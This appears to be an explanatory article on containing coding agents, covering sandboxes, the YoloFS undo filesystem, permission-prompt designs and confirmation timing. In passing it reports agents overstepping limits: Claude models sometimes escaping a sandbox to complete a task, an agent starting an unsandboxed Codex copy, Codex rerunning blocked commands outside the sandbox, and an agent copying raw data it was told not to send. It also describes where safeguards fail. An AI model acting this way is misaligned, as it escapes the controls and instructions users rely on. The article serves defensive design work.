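At OpenAI, the blocked actions were often routine network calls or simple Python scripts. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switched to full access or wrote very broad allow rules. One settings file they found always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no prompts.

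Codex originally had no sandbox on Windows. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that users had to approve nearly every command, including reads, or give Codex full access. OpenAI's first prototype needed no administrator rights, but programs could ignore its network limits. The current version enforces those limits with the Windows firewall, which requires an administrator to approve one prompt during setup.

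### Damage inside the boundary

An agent in a sandbox can still damage whatever it needs for its work. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent can still change the code in a writable project and, if it has network access, leak any data it can read. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools and any connected MCP servers run directly on the user's machine unless the user runs the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

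Allowing a network address can permit more than the user intended. A security report led Anthropic to treat each approved address as permission for everything an agent can do there, according to *How we contain Claude across products*. For example, allowing GitHub for downloads may also let an agent delete a branch.

Claude Code on the web sets a narrower limit by keeping the user's Git credentials outside the sandbox. A relay checks each Git operation before adding the credentials, and one check is that the agent pushes only to the branch configured for the session. The relay should therefore block an attempt to delete a dozen other branches, without needing a person to read a prompt or a model to interpret "old".

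Anthropic went further with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. It decided that people who don't write code shouldn't have to judge shell commands, so Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user selects. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable without deletion. The last setting would stop the agent from deleting a file, but probably not from overwriting its contents.

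Even these limits can fail. Anthropic reports that Claude models have sometimes escaped a sandbox in order to complete a task.

### One command through YoloFS

Undo can protect the files that a sandbox has to leave writable. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, an experimental Linux filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In one of their tests, a user asks the agent to run a project's code formatter, but the script that runs it also deletes documentation.

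1. The agent runs the command without a prompt. It sees the user's files in their usual places.
2. When the command changes a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes the copy. When the command deletes a file, YoloFS records the deletion in a journal. The originals stay untouched, but the agent sees the changed version.
3. After the command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and lists every file the command created, changed or deleted.
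4. Claude saw that the formatter had rewritten two source files and deleted two documents. It restored the previous snapshot, read the script and concluded that the script was destructive.
5. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

Git is a weaker form of undo because it tracks only selected files inside the project, and an agent can delete the folder that holds the history.

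Undo cannot reverse the leak of a secret, so YoloFS prompts the user before a command reads sensitive files, which by default include everything in the user's home directory. The prompt shows the file and the operation, and the user's answer can become a rule for any command that tries to read that file. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access so that the agent doesn't wait indefinitely.

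Like Caper's snapshots, those in YoloFS cover only files on the user's machine, so they could not bring back the branches on the server.

### What the YoloFS tests measured

The formatter was one of 11 tasks in which Zhong and colleagues hid damage behind a routine command. Some commands ran readable scripts, and others ran compiled programs with no source code. The researchers gave Claude Code no hint to look for damage.

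Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With it, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes because they seemed to be part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original. The original would stay intact until the user committed the changes.

With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's success runs from 39% to 94%. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. Nobody tested whether people would catch the three cases the agent missed. In a separate speed test based on Linux kernel work, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files. No one can read a list that long, so a user might approve it as reflexively as any permission prompt.

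The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. A script answered the prompts, always choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" where it could.

| | Tasks completed | Tool calls per task | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
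| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.9 | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interactions with the user, mainly because it needed none for work inside the project. But Codex needed as few as YoloFS did, with an ordinary sandbox and no undo. Codex made more tool calls because it tried each command in the sandbox first and reran blocked ones outside it.

The interaction count leaves out the final review, since the agent doesn't need it to make progress. If a user committed after each of these short tasks, YoloFS would average 1.4 interactions per task, more than Claude Code alone. YoloFS should do better in a long session, where one review could replace dozens of prompts. Claude Code's default has also changed since the test. A model approver now answers many of the prompts that the script had to answer.

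### Showing what a request would complete

When an action cannot be undone, the permission prompt has to give the user enough information to make a good decision. Most prompts show only the next step, which can look harmless when the problem is in an earlier step.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the user sees no reason in the prompt to refuse.

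Their alternative quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact action and states the combined effect. In this case, the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows, so sending it would give that data to the auditor. A separate recorder tracks where each file came from, so the statement does not depend on the agent's account of its own work. The user then judges whether the effect breaks the instruction.

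The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and divided them among four displays. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in total.

| What participants saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
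| Those details, the original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the combined effect was associated with a further drop of 8.3 percentage points in unsafe approvals, but this could be chance. After adjustment, the drop was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. The new display made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

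People also refused more legitimate requests as the displays became more detailed. This could matter more in real use than in the experiment, where half the requests were unsafe. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and people behave as they did in the study. Compared with the short description, the fullest display would lead them to refuse about 190 more legitimate requests for every additional harmful one they caught.

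In the earlier cost model, the better catch rate adds $0.62 to the value of each prompt and the extra reading costs $0.28, so the fullest display is worthwhile if each wrongful refusal costs less than about $6. A refusal that makes the agent try another route might cost less than that, but one that stalls a long job could easily cost more.

The recorder can also miss problems. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A user who relies on the combined statement may look less closely for the violations the monitor missed.

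For the branch deletion, a fuller prompt might read, "Deletes 12 branches on the shared server. Three contain work saved nowhere else. You asked to clean up the old branches." Salerno and colleagues recommend making consequences and reversibility clearer in this way. They also suggest letting users indicate whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. If a developer can only refuse the deletion, the agent has to guess whether she objects to one branch on the list or doesn't want it to touch the server at all.

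### Choosing when to ask

If an agent asks for confirmation only at the end, it may build hours of work on an early mistake, but if it asks after every step, the user can never leave. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues that treated the timing of confirmations as a scheduling problem and placed them at points within a task. The 48 participants preferred this to the single confirmation at the end that existing systems use, though their preference doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

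A simple calculation, separate from that study, shows what the best interval depends on. Suppose each step has a chance e of a mistake and takes s minutes to redo, and each check costs c minutes and catches every mistake made since the last one. If the agent asks after every k steps, the cost per step is about

c / k + e · s · k / 2

The first term is the time spent on checks, and the second is the work lost after a mistake. The total is lowest when k = √(2c / (e · s)). If a check takes one minute, a step takes half a minute to redo and one step in 50 goes wrong, the agent should ask roughly once every 14 steps. If the user is often away and the average check takes ten minutes, the best interval grows to about 45 steps.

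So when the user is away, an agent should ask less often about work it can redo. The formula does not apply to irreversible actions, so the agent should ask before deleting the shared branches even if it asked about something else a minute earlier.

The right interval also differs between people. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system by Shukla and colleagues that learns guidelines from a developer's decisions and feedback and uses them to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. Hedwig can adapt as the developer's preferences change between tasks and over time.

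Learning preferences from approvals is risky if people approve without reading. A developer who has approved 50 requests to push code may trust the agent, or she may just be tired. A system that treated her clicks as a preference would ask her less often about the actions she had stopped checking. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. Explicit feedback, such as "never ask me about test runs", is better evidence, though such standing rules did not help people block more overreach in Yan's experiment.

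### What products have adopted

Wang and colleagues compared five kinds of protection across 59 papers and 21 agent systems on the market as of April 2026, and found that three of the five were in wide use.

| Option | Effort for the user | Protection | Systems using it | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can reach | Moderate | Moderate | 16 of 21 | 4 |
| Approval while the agent works | High | High | 15 of 21 | 5 |
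| Rules written by the user | High | Moderate to high | 14 of 21 | 13 |

The ratings for effort and protection are the researchers' own judgements. They rate approval as highly protective because every sensitive action needs consent, but their review also describes users turning into "OK-button machines". In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, approval gave little protection. Wang and colleagues rate limits as moderate, partly because users keep widening them by clicking "always allow" and nothing narrows them again. Their five categories do not include undo.

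The review found no commercial users of the other two options. Eight papers covered labelling data by how far the agent should trust it, an approach the researchers think fits poorly with how people understand their work. Five covered intent anchoring, in which a model checks each action against the user's original request.

Wang and colleagues also wrote that risk-adaptive screening, which varies the scrutiny of an action with its risk, had "zero production adoption". That claim was doubtful even in April, when Claude Code and Codex both offered model approvers. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review considers an action's likely impact and the user's intent, which makes it a form of intent anchoring too. By the end of 2026, a model approver was the default in Claude Code and in Cursor's recommended setup.

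The claim is more defensible if "screening" means sending risky actions to a person, because model approvers usually send refusals back to the agent rather than to a person.

Wang and colleagues took the lack of adoption as evidence that human involvement is more reliable than a model's judgement. The later releases weaken that argument, but they do not show that models are more reliable, because companies also choose protections that users will leave switched on.
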